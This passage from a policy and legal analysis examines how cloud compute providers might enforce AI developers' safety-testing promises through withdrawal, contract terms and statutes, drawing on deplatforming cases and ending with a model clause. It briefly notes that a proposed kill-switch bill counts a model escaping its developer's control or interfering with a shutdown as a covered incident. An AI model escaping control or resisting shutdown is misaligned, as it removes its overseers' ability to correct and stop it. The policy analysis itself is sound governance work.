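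But liability for serving a *known* violator would also give providers a reason not to find out whether their customers are breaking the rules. If providers stopped looking and the chance of detection fell from 30% to 5%, the expected penalty would fall from $144 million to $24 million. Legislators could require reasonable checks, but these would have to be better at revealing skipped tests than providers' current checks.

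Liability could also make providers too quick to leave. A provider that faces $3 billion in damages may drop a developer because of a rumour, particularly if it has a right to terminate for convenience and another customer is waiting. Developers would then be more likely to lose a cluster without having committed a breach, so they would again have less reason to comply.

### Does a duty to supply remove the sanction?

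On one view, a duty to supply would weaken enforcement by removing the threat of withdrawal. If a provider had to keep serving a developer whatever the developer did, the chance of withdrawal would be zero and so would the expected penalty. Even a duty with exceptions might weaken enforcement, because developers could keep their access to compute for months while they disputed a breach in court. Regulators rarely have the power to cut off compute themselves.

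On the other view, the duty would only stop providers from abusing the sanction. A provider could still leave after a serious breach, but not because it wanted the chips or disliked a competitor. Compliance would then protect the developer's access to its cluster.

The table tests these views in the scarce market, again with illustrative numbers. The chance of detection is 30%, the loss from interruption is $600 million and the gain from breach is $50 million.

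| Rule | Withdrawal after a detected breach | Withdrawal without one | Expected penalty for breach | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider may leave for any reason | 80% | 60% | $36 million | Skips the tests |
| Provider must always supply | 0% | 0% | 0 | Skips them |
| Provider may leave for a serious breach, with quick proof | 50% | 5% | $81 million | Finishes them |
| The same exception, with slow or difficult proof | 25% | 5% | $36 million | Skips them |

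The objection holds for an absolute duty and may hold for a duty with an exception that is hard to use. In the last row, the developer faces the same $36 million penalty as when the provider could leave for any reason. But if a breach can be proved quickly, a limited duty makes the threat more than twice as strong, even though the provider withdraws less often after a breach. This result assumes that a provider with a free exit right would often leave a compliant developer. If the chance of leaving a compliant developer were 10% instead of 60%, the free exit right would produce a penalty of $126 million, and a duty to supply would only weaken enforcement.

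A limited duty could also make providers look harder for breaches. When compute is scarce, a provider that can earn more from another customer would want to prove a serious breach, because that would be its only way out of the contract. If this raised the chance of detection from 30% to 50%, the expected penalty in the third row would rise to $135 million. The provider would also be tempted to exaggerate minor breaches, so an independent party would have to decide which breaches were serious.

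A transition period would weaken the penalty, because the developer could find other machines in that time. If it reduced the developer's loss from $600 million to $400 million, the penalty in the third row would be $54 million, barely enough to make the developer finish the tests. A longer period would probably be too generous to a developer in serious breach, but it would not weaken the penalty if only developers that had kept their promises received it.

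In the slack market, a duty to supply would change little. The provider already wants to keep the developer as a customer, and the developer could replace the cluster cheaply if it left. Even if the provider were certain to withdraw after finding the breach, the expected penalty would be $30 million, less than the $50 million the developer gains by skipping the tests.

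## What happened when infrastructure providers withdrew?

Infrastructure providers have dropped customers over misconduct several times, and most of those customers found a new provider within weeks. None of the cases below involves a compute provider cutting off a large AI developer for breaking safety terms. The AI cases concern unpaid bills, websites that make or publish fake sexual images, and a developer that withdrew its models from another company. Researchers have studied withdrawal more closely in cases where the customer was a website.

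### Stability AI's unpaid bills

Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, fell behind on its compute bills in 2023. In an internal forecast from that October, which Forbes obtained, the company estimated its compute costs for the year at $99 million. Data Center Dynamics reports that Stability had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and didn't plan to pay the $7 million due for August. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave. These debts total $9.6 million, not counting AWS's bills for September and October. Stability had less than $4 million in cash, according to The Decoder.

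It isn't clear whether any of the three providers threatened to cut Stability off. *Instability at Stability AI* reports that the company still had revenue of $5.4 million in February 2024, so someone was presumably still supplying it with compute. The article also reports that Stability often paid late and considered reselling access to the chips it had leased.

Non-payment is the easiest breach for a provider to prove, yet these providers seem to have tolerated it for months. They had good reason to wait, because a developer without compute can't earn the money to repay its debts. Amazon was similarly patient with Builder.ai. A provider that tolerates millions in missed payments may well tolerate a skipped safety test, which costs it nothing, although a safety scandal could embarrass it more than a late payment.

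### Hosting for "nudify" services

"Nudify" services use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images without their consent. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports that more than 200 of these services exist and that they build on openly available models. Many depend on well-known companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudify websites by the publication Indicator. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of the sites (73%), and 53 sites let visitors sign in through Google.

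Those figures measure how much the sites depended on a few companies, not how many sites Amazon and Cloudflare dropped once they knew about them or how quickly the dropped sites found other hosts. Dropping one site may achieve little, because anyone can download a similar model and start another site. Only the developer of a frontier model normally has its weights, so cutting off that developer could do more to keep the model out of use.

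MrDeepFakes, a site that published fake pornography and had more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025, apparently because a provider withdrew. Its operators wrote in a closing notice that an unnamed "critical service provider" had "terminated service permanently" and that a loss of data made it impossible to continue. The notice is weak evidence, because the operators may have had other reasons to stop. But if it was accurate, the loss of data made the closure permanent. A developer whose only copy of its weights is with its provider faces the same danger.

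### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding assistant. SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It said that X had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought X, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms.

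OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of breaking its contract, which let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it described as the maximum under the contract, but refused to supply future models such as Astra. Cursor could choose an earlier end date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

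OpenAI may have feared misuse, but it also had a commercial reason to leave. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor partly to compete with it. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, says the withdrawal "turns model access into a competitive instrument". Because OpenAI had a right to leave after the sale, it didn't have to prove which motive mattered more. A compute provider with a similar clause could drop a developer as soon as a company the provider distrusted bought it, before the new owner had broken any safety term.

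Cursor can replace OpenAI's models more easily than a developer can replace a cluster. It can offer its users other models, and IDC notes that those users can still reach OpenAI's models through their own accounts. Unlike a developer that loses its compute, Cursor can also train a replacement, and it was training a model with SpaceX before the sale closed.

### Parler's users after the cut-off

When Parler failed to get an injunction against AWS in January 2021, it had to find another host. Many large hosting companies refused it before SkySilk, a small provider near Los Angeles, took it on, The New York Times (2021) reported. The site returned on 15 February after about five weeks offline. By then its chief executive had left, and its older posts were missing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021).

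WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* reports that Parler also returned with new community guidelines and a promise to remove posts that incited violence. AWS said it had warned Parler about such posts before suspending it (Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). Losing its host may therefore have led Parler to change its rules when warnings alone had not. But app stores had dropped Parler too, and it may have changed the rules partly to satisfy them.

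*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examined where Parler's users went after the shutdown. The study used data on about 113,000 Americans who were paid to let the research company Nielsen track their internet use. It compared 344 of them who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, but spent little or no time on Parler. If the two groups' habits would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown, any difference between their changes was due to it.

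The shutdown reduced the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on desktop computers and 17.6 points on mobile devices. But it raised the chance that the same person visited another fringe network by 10.9 points on desktop and 15.9 points on mobile. Their use of fringe networks as a whole didn't change significantly. (The study treats Parler as offline until 25 February, ten days after the press reported its return, so it may slightly understate the fall in visits to Parler.)

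These results come from a period of exceptional political unrest, and they measure visits rather than violent posts. Still, Parler's users mostly moved to networks that were no stricter, which suggests that the effect of a provider cutting off an AI developer would depend on where the developer's customers went. Cutting it off would make them safer if they moved to models that had passed proper tests, but not if they moved to a competitor that tested even less.

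### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

In 2022, a series of internet companies stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) measured the effects in *No Easy Way Out*. They collected about 10.1 million posts by 59,160 users, covering the forum's history from 2013 to the end of 2022. They also used traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, after checking its figures against 19 million traffic records of their own.

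The campaign began on Twitter on 22 August, after a forum member sent police to a Canadian trans activist's home with a false report of murder. Cloudflare was protecting the forum from attacks that flood a site with traffic to knock it offline. On 31 August, Cloudflare said that it would rather act on court orders than on popular opinion. Three days later it dropped the forum, saying that there was an "immediate threat to human life" and that the legal process was too slow. The forum moved to a Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, which dropped it after two days. Another replacement, DiamWall, dropped it on 15 September.

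The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September. It then ran for almost a month, until Zayo, one of the few companies that carry traffic across the internet's backbone, blocked it and took it offline for another week. Vu and colleagues think this was probably the most extensive industry effort of its kind, yet the two outages lasted only 15 days in total.

By the end of 2022, the forum's posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, but about half of the core members stayed, and they posted about three times a day, compared with 3.5 before. The publicity also attracted people, with visits rising by around 50% immediately after Cloudflare's decision and almost 1,500 newcomers joining. For two weeks, their posts scored at least twice as high as before on an automated measure of toxicity.

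The forum later regained its earlier level of activity for a time, before moving mainly to the dark web in mid-2023. Its unusually persistent owner kept changing suppliers, built his own defence against attacks and eventually hosted the forum through a company he had founded. Vu and colleagues conclude that action against individual providers is unlikely to be very effective unless someone also stops the people who keep a site running. They had no data on harassment outside the forum, so the campaign may have protected some victims even though the forum survived.

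Two other companies' treatment of Kiwi Farms shows how notice and the availability of alternatives can matter. In 2021, DreamHost stopped registering the forum's web address but gave it 14 days to find another registrar, and the forum suffered no disruption. In 2023, the Greek company Harica gave the forum three days to replace the security certificates for its dark-web site. Harica postponed its decision after someone pointed out that only one other authority issued such certificates. A compute provider might similarly hesitate if a developer had nowhere else to go, unless the provider wanted the chips for itself.

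### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from a customer but kept providing others. The Guardian reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August and said its standard terms prohibited using Azure to store data from mass surveillance of civilians.

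On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He said Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Many other agreements, such as Office and Windows licences, also continued, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

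Microsoft relied on its own financial statements, emails and other business records, and didn't look at the recordings because it treats customers' content as private. The records contained evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. In May, before the Guardian's report, Microsoft had said that reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access. A provider that suspected a developer of skipping tests might also have to rely on outsiders.

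Microsoft's action may have come too late to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 seems to have moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, and it planned to transfer the data to AWS, according to sources in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Berger (2025) notes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that Israeli officials said they had backed up the data and that operations had not suffered.

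Later court filings cast some doubt on the officials' account. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) reports that an Israeli security agency told the FBI it had been unable to open the original recordings for an American prosecution since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked access to them. Only one news outlet appears to have reported this, and the agency didn't say that anyone had deleted the recordings. Safety enforcement could face a similar problem if a provider locked a developer's whole account, because an auditor might lose access to the test logs needed to decide whether the developer had broken its promise.

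Microsoft could target specific subscriptions because the ministry had bought them separately. A developer that rents a whole cluster usually decides which chips run which model, so the provider may have no way to disable only the untested model. The provider could ask for one in the contract, for example by requiring the developer to run each public model from a separate account.

### How the cases compare

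| Case | Speed and notice | Evidence of a breach | Substitute | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Months of late payment; no confirmed cut-off | Unpaid bills | Unclear; it owed money to three providers | Still had revenue in early 2024 |
| MrDeepFakes | Not known | Not known | A new host couldn't restore lost data | Closed |
| Cursor | 76 days' notice | None against Cursor; earlier conduct of Musk's companies | Other models, and users' own OpenAI accounts | Too early to judge |
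| Parler | Little more than a day's notice, after earlier warnings | Public posts | A small host, after many refusals | New rules; many users also turned to similar sites |
| Kiwi Farms | Cloudflare left 12 days after the campaign began | Public posts and threats | Smaller providers, then the owner's own company | Activity halved, then recovered for a time |
| Unit 8200 | Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's report | Press reports and Microsoft's business records | Reportedly AWS | Lost some services and kept others |

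AWS and Cloudflare acted within days of a crisis, and they could read the offending posts themselves. Microsoft couldn't see the recordings and took seven weeks, even with a detailed newspaper investigation to guide it. A provider would probably need at least as long to establish that a developer had skipped a test, unless the developer admitted it.

Companies whose services were easy to replace also had less power over the customer. When Cloudflare withdrew, activity on Kiwi Farms fell by only about 20% at first, because DDoS-Guard was available as a replacement. Activity fell to zero only after more companies withdrew. One company's withdrawal kept Parler offline for much longer, because many other hosts refused to take it.

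These cases probably understate how often a threat to withdraw works, because outsiders rarely hear about a customer that fixes a problem after a private warning. It is also unclear from these cases whether withdrawing service deterred other customers from behaving badly. The providers generally had little to lose. Parler can't have been a major source of income for AWS, whereas Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion.

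### Why an AI developer may recover more slowly

A website can run on ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, and it needs only one of them to accept it. Suppose 100 hosts could serve a controversial website and each independently has a 5% chance of accepting it. The chance that at least one accepts is 99.4%. If only five companies could supply an AI developer's cluster, the developer would have about a 23% chance of finding a replacement under the same assumptions.

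But a frontier developer is a much more attractive customer than Parler was. If each of the five companies had a 50% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one would rises to 97%. The developer's main problem would then be finding enough chips. SkySilk could host Parler without owning a large data centre, but a provider can't replace the 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 unless it has that many free, and even a willing provider may have no capacity to offer for months.

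The owner of Kiwi Farms could also become his own provider. An AI developer can try the same, but it needs land, a large supply of electricity and billions of dollars' worth of chips. This won't help much unless the developer starts long before the cut-off.

Moving the data should be relatively easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If Unit 8200 took a week to move 8,000 terabytes, it could have moved that model in about two and a half minutes. A developer with similar connections could move its weights out even on ten days' notice, but it might then wait a year for a cluster to run its next training job.

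The developer would resume serving its models sooner than training new ones, though, especially if it limited usage while it looked for more chips. Its public chatbot might return within weeks, much as Parler did, while its research remained stalled. If the provider had cut off service because the chatbot was untested, it would have stopped the research for longer than it stopped the chatbot.

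## Which contract and statutory terms could fit safety enforcement?

A better contract would let the provider restrict an untested chatbot without affecting the rest of the cluster, get a quick ruling on whether the developer broke its promise, and then either restore service or end it in stages. Other industries already use most of these terms, and legislators have begun to propose some of them for AI.

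### Restricting one model before the whole cluster

Graduated measures give a provider options between a warning letter and termination. The provider might cap the developer's compute at its present level, or stop training while letting the developer keep serving users. If the problem is a model already on sale, the provider would instead cut off the compute used to serve users and let training continue. It would suspend the whole service only if milder steps failed, and terminate only as a last resort.

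The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains a fuller list. Two congressmen introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring large developers to be able to slow a model down, reduce its compute, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move users to a backup system or an earlier version. A contract could usefully copy the last of these measures, because businesses that depend on the model could keep working with a version that had passed its tests.

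The contract would have to require a separate account for each public model and forbid the developer from moving a restricted model onto chips that are still running.

Mild measures may also deter too little. Suppose again that the developer gains $50 million by releasing its model three months early and has a 30% chance of getting caught. If it only has to take the model offline at once when caught, it loses the $50 million in that case but still expects to gain $35 million (70% × $50 million). To deter it, getting caught would have to cost about $117 million more. Courts might not enforce a contractual fine of that size, because English and American law both limit sums that mainly punish a breach. Better detection would work more reliably. If the chance of detection were 90%, an extra cost of about $6 million would be enough.

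### A certificate before release

The contract could make breaches more likely to be detected by requiring a certificate from an independent expert before each release. The provider could then identify a breach without knowing what happened inside the developer. It would only have to see that a model was on sale without a certificate, which is almost as easy to prove as an unpaid bill.

The same expert could decide disputes. A 1996 British statute lets either party to most construction contracts refer a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The decision binds both sides until a court or arbitrator decides otherwise, so construction can continue in the meantime.

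An expert on AI tests would need access to the developer's internal systems. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal tools and systems, with specified confidential information redacted. People with that access could probably tell whether a test took place. But the redactions may leave an expert guessing, and an expert paid by the developer has a reason to favour it. The parties could share the cost and appoint the expert for the contract's full term.

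A five-year contract also needs a way to update the tests, because the ones the parties list today may be useless for a model built in 2030. The expert could replace an outdated test with an equivalent one of similar cost. If the expert had broader power to change the tests, the developer would again fear new demands after it has committed its money.

A public regulator would be more independent than a private expert and could act on the same evidence against every developer. It would probably be slower, but an expert who takes six months to decide loses the advantage of speed.

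### Cure periods with an emergency exception

Google's standard terms already give customers time to correct most breaches but let Google suspend service immediately for serious threats. The usual 30-day cure period would be too short for the missing safety tests in the example, which would take three months. The contract could instead require the developer to take the model offline within 48 hours and finish the tests by a date the expert sets.

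A provider that wants its chips back has an incentive to call any breach an emergency. The contract can limit the emergency exception to danger to life or essential services, and end an emergency suspension after 72 hours unless the expert confirms it. With that time limit, however, a dangerous model might come back online because nobody had gathered enough evidence in time.

### Winding down, custody and step-in

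A paid wind-down keeps the service running at the contract price for a fixed time after the provider decides to leave. EU rules secure something similar for banks. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days while refusing to supply it with new models. A compute contract could set a similar limit, letting the developer serve its certified models but not train new ones during the wind-down.

A 90-day wind-down may still be too short. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies buying AI businesses, warns that a business may be unable to replace lost capacity on comparable terms within a reasonable time. A wind-down also fails if the developer can't pay. The provider could ask for a deposit, which would be about $30 million for 90 days of a cluster that costs $120 million a year.

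A custody term protects the weights during the dispute by having an independent custodian hold an encrypted copy that the provider can't lock or delete. Software customers have long used a similar arrangement, called escrow, to get a supplier's source code if the supplier fails. The Kill Switch bill would require a developer to preserve its weights and usage records after a shutdown order. A contract should also cover the test logs, because the expert needs them.

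Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, although splitting the decryption key would prevent the custodian from opening its copy alone. Custody also can't contain a dangerous model, because the developer may have other copies to run elsewhere.

Step-in rights let someone take over a failing party's role so the contract can continue. Lenders to power stations and toll roads commonly have them. A&O Shearman reports that GPU contracts contemplate step-in rights for the customer. These would normally let the customer take over work the provider had failed to do. For safety enforcement, the more useful version would put an independent operator in the developer's place to keep certified models running for hospitals and other users who need them.

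Few outsiders could run a frontier model without the developer's engineers. The operator might also need the provider's consent, because many compute contracts restrict transfers and some bar transfers to the provider's competitors. Mayer Brown says a contract may let the provider demand all the remaining minimum spending if control of the customer changes without consent. With four years left on the example cluster, the provider could demand $480 million on the day the operator took over. The parties would therefore have to approve possible operators when they sign the contract.

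### The same terms at every provider

A developer with four providers can move a restricted model from one to another unless all four contracts contain the same safety terms. Loan agreements address a similar problem with cross-default clauses, which let a lender act when the borrower defaults on a different loan. Compute contracts could likewise give every provider the right to restrict a model after a single expert decision.

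But a mistaken decision would then affect all the developer's clusters at once. Antitrust law also makes it risky for providers to agree on the terms among themselves, though a developer could offer identical terms to each. Even then, each provider might wait for another to act.

A simpler term would avoid much of this. The developer could promise each provider that it won't offer an uncertified model on anyone's chips. Moving the model elsewhere would then breach the original provider's contract too, and that provider could enforce the promise without help from its competitors.

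### Microsoft's promise to European governments

Continuity promises address the opposite problem, a provider that stops service too readily. On 30 April 2025, Microsoft said it would "promptly and vigorously contest", including in court, any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. It promised to include this commitment in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. In *One year on*, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) wrote on Microsoft's behalf that the company had made the commitment legally binding in those contracts.

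Microsoft also promised continuity arrangements that it would put in place if it found itself losing in court, according to Chan (2025), in *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*. European partners would keep services running, and Microsoft would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use it. Microsoft has since announced a partnership for such crises with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. These arrangements combine custody with step-in rights, so they are a useful precedent for both.

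The promise has limits. Microsoft agreed to fight an order, but not to disobey one if it loses. A private AI developer gets no protection unless it negotiates its own clause. The wording also covers government orders and not Microsoft's own decisions, such as its suspension of Nayara three months later on its reading of EU sanctions. (Nayara is an Indian company, so the European promise wouldn't have helped it anyway.)

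Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis firm, left open whether the commitments were "more theatre or reality". ITPro's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments* notes that Microsoft has said it "cannot guarantee" data sovereignty for French customers if American authorities demand access under US law. A promise of continued service has the same weakness, because a contract can't override a law that binds the provider. Even with Microsoft's code, a partner would still need a large cluster of chips to keep a frontier developer running.

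After Hegseth's post about Anthropic, a developer might want a similar promise from its cloud provider to contest orders. The promise should cover only orders of doubtful legality, because a duty to contest every order would make the provider fight a justified order to stop a dangerous model. It should also let the provider obey an order while challenging it.

### What a statute could add

A developer with several offers of compute can refuse all these terms, and a provider can decide not to enforce them. A statute could remove some of that choice.

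#### A duty to supply, with a safety exception

A duty to supply would protect a developer that had passed its tests from a provider that just wanted more money. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could use its 90-day exit to end Anthropic's contract when compute was scarce, then sign a new one at two or three times the price, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, doubling the price would cost Anthropic another $37 billion a year.

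Musk replied that either side can exit, and that SpaceX's revenue will fall if compute becomes plentiful and cheap. This is a good objection to a duty that binds only the provider. Providers would have to keep serving customers when prices rose but would lose them when prices fell, so they would probably charge more or build less. Legislators could limit the duty to a fixed term that both sides had accepted. The statute would then mainly strengthen the developer's remedy by letting it demand the compute instead of capped damages. The safety exception would still need a quick way to prove a breach.

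#### A duty to stop on a regulator's order

A regulator can reach every provider with one decision and, unlike a provider, would not gain from reselling the chips. Heim and colleagues point to aviation, where airlines must refuse to board passengers who commit specified violations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against overly broad powers. Under the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, developers would test for a defined set of risks and answer to an agency that could act on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would be based on worldwide revenue and increase for repeated violations.

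The Kill Switch bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order proportionate measures, up to a shutdown, after a "covered incident". A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

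The bill covers companies that operate very large models, offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It therefore doesn't cover a company that only rents out chips, but it might cover a cloud company that also sells access to a model. Covered incidents include a model escaping its developer's control, interfering with a shutdown, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Skipping tests wouldn't count as a covered incident.

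In the UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an AI emergency. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Lords were still considering the bill in late August, and Parliament's list of amendments then included a government amendment that tied ministers' directions to national security risks.

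Stop orders can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes the concern that businesses using the models could face disruption, and shutting a whole data centre could cut off unrelated customers too. A government may also misuse the power, as in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which a court found to be retaliation. Quick judicial review would reduce that danger, but a company could still lose weeks of revenue before a court ruled.

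Fines might be too small to make a large provider obey. The Kill Switch bill would cap the fine for defying an order at $20 million a day. If legislators extended the bill to compute providers, the maximum fine would be less than a fifth of what SpaceX will receive from Anthropic each day at the full rate. Congress would have to pass the bill before its current session ends in early January, or the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. IBTimes UK reports that Democrats plan to pursue laws on independent testing and corporate liability in the next Congress.

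#### Immunity for good-faith withdrawal

A provider that fears a lawsuit may leave a dangerous model running while its lawyers study the contract. Immunity from such suits would let it act sooner. American law already protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith, and a 2015 cybersecurity law protects companies that share information about threats. But Congress can let such protections lapse. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) warned in September that the 2015 law's protections would expire at the end of the month unless Congress passed new legislation.

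Broad immunity would do little to make withdrawal affordable for a provider that needs the developer's rent. In the slack market described earlier, the provider would still lose $233 million by withdrawing, down from $263 million. In the scarce market, immunity would increase the provider's profit on dropping a blameless developer from $50 million to $170 million, unless the developer could prove bad faith. A narrower immunity would cover only a short emergency suspension, during which the provider couldn't rent the chips to anyone else or use them itself.

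#### Compensation for mistaken withdrawal

Making the provider pay the developer's whole loss of $600 million would discourage opportunism, because dropping a blameless developer in the scarce market would then bring a $430 million loss instead of a $50 million profit. Withdrawing after a breach by the developer would still be worth $20 million to a provider that thought it had a 25% chance of losing in court, but a provider slightly less confident of winning would leave the untested model online.

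When a regulator orders the withdrawal, the state could pay instead. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, an authority that suspends the sale of goods on safety grounds must compensate the owner if the goods broke no safety rule and the owner wasn't at fault. For a frontier model, compensation could exceed the regulator's annual budget and make the regulator too cautious about ordering withdrawals. A levy on developers could fund the payments, but careful developers would then help pay for the regulator's mistakes about other developers.

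### One combined clause

A contract could combine the most useful of these terms as follows:

1. The developer won't offer a new model to the public, on anyone's chips, until the expert certifies that it has finished the listed tests.
2. A provider that alleges a breach sends its evidence to the developer and the expert.
3. The developer takes the model offline within 48 hours. If it refuses, the provider may switch off the chips that serve that model.
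4. If the provider reasonably believes the model endangers life or essential services, it may immediately suspend as much service as necessary. The suspension lapses after 72 hours unless the expert confirms it.
5. The expert decides within 14 days of the notice. The decision binds both sides until a court or arbitrator reverses it.
6. The developer finishes the tests by a date the expert sets, at most 90 days after the decision. The model stays offline until then.
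7. If the developer misses that date, the provider may end the contract after a 90-day paid wind-down, during which the developer can't train new models. A custodian keeps the weights and test logs, and an approved operator may step in if the developer can't continue.
8. The developer pays for any switched-off chips into a neutral account, and the provider may not use or re-rent them before the decision. The winner receives the money. A provider that was wrong also pays the developer's proven losses, up to a separate cap.

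The provider's lenders would probably want to approve these terms, because they may hold its customer contracts as security for their loans.

### The clause in a dispute

Suppose the contract in the opening case had contained this clause, the cluster cost $120 million a year, and the new model used a fifth of the cluster.

| Day | What happens | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer releases the model without a certificate. The provider gives notice, and the developer replies that it did equivalent tests | Everything |
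| 2 | The developer refuses to withdraw the model, so the provider switches off the chips serving it | Research and older models, on 80% of the cluster |
| 3–13 | The expert examines the test logs and hears both sides | The same 80% |
| 14 | The expert finds a breach and sets day 104 as the deadline. The provider receives about $800,000 from the neutral account | The whole cluster, but without the new model |
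| 104, if the tests are complete | The expert certifies the model | Everything |
| 104, if they aren't | The wind-down begins | Certified models, with no new training |
| 194 | The contract ends after the wind-down | Nothing |

If the developer waits for the decision before resuming its tests, its model returns about two weeks later than if it had finished them before release. At a rate of $50 million per three months, that delay costs nearly $8 million, slightly more than the loss needed for deterrence when detection is 90% likely. A developer that resumed testing during the dispute would lose less, so the parties might add a modest charge for releasing without a certificate.

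#### If the provider is a rival

A provider that sells competing models shouldn't see the test logs, which could reveal how the developer's model works. The expert should approve any emergency suspension before it starts. The contract could also bar the provider from using the cluster for its own models for a year after termination, which would remove some of its incentive to exaggerate safety concerns.

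But a rival may be too lenient. According to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), SpaceX earns more than half its money from renting compute to those two companies. It might prefer to ignore a breach. The expert should therefore be able to start the procedure without waiting for the provider to complain.

#### If the allegation is false

Suppose the alleged new model is a minor update that the expert's earlier certificate already covers. On day 14 the expert rejects the complaint, the chips come back on and the developer recovers the $800,000. The provider must also pay the developer about $6.7 million for profit lost during the 12 days the model was offline.

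That mistake is small compared with switching off the whole cluster, which could have cost the developer $600 million, of which it could have recovered at most $120 million. The smaller liability also makes it safer for an honest provider to act on imperfect evidence. But if the expert is wrong, the developer must keep its model offline until a court or arbitrator corrects the mistake.

#### If the danger is immediate

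Suppose a hospital reports on day 0 that someone is using the model to disable its computers. The provider switches off the chips serving the model within the hour and tells the expert and the authorities. If it can't isolate the model, it suspends the whole cluster.

The suspension lapses unless the expert confirms the danger by day 3. If the expert confirms it, the model stays offline until the developer fixes the problem. The rest of the cluster restarts as soon as the provider can separate the model from the other work. The wind-down terms never entitle the developer to keep the dangerous model running.

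If the developer also serves the model from three other companies' clusters, it has promised to take the model offline there too, but the provider would need a court order to enforce that promise. A government could act against all four providers only if it had the legal power. Even the Kill Switch bill might not help, because an attack on one hospital might not meet its definition of a covered incident.
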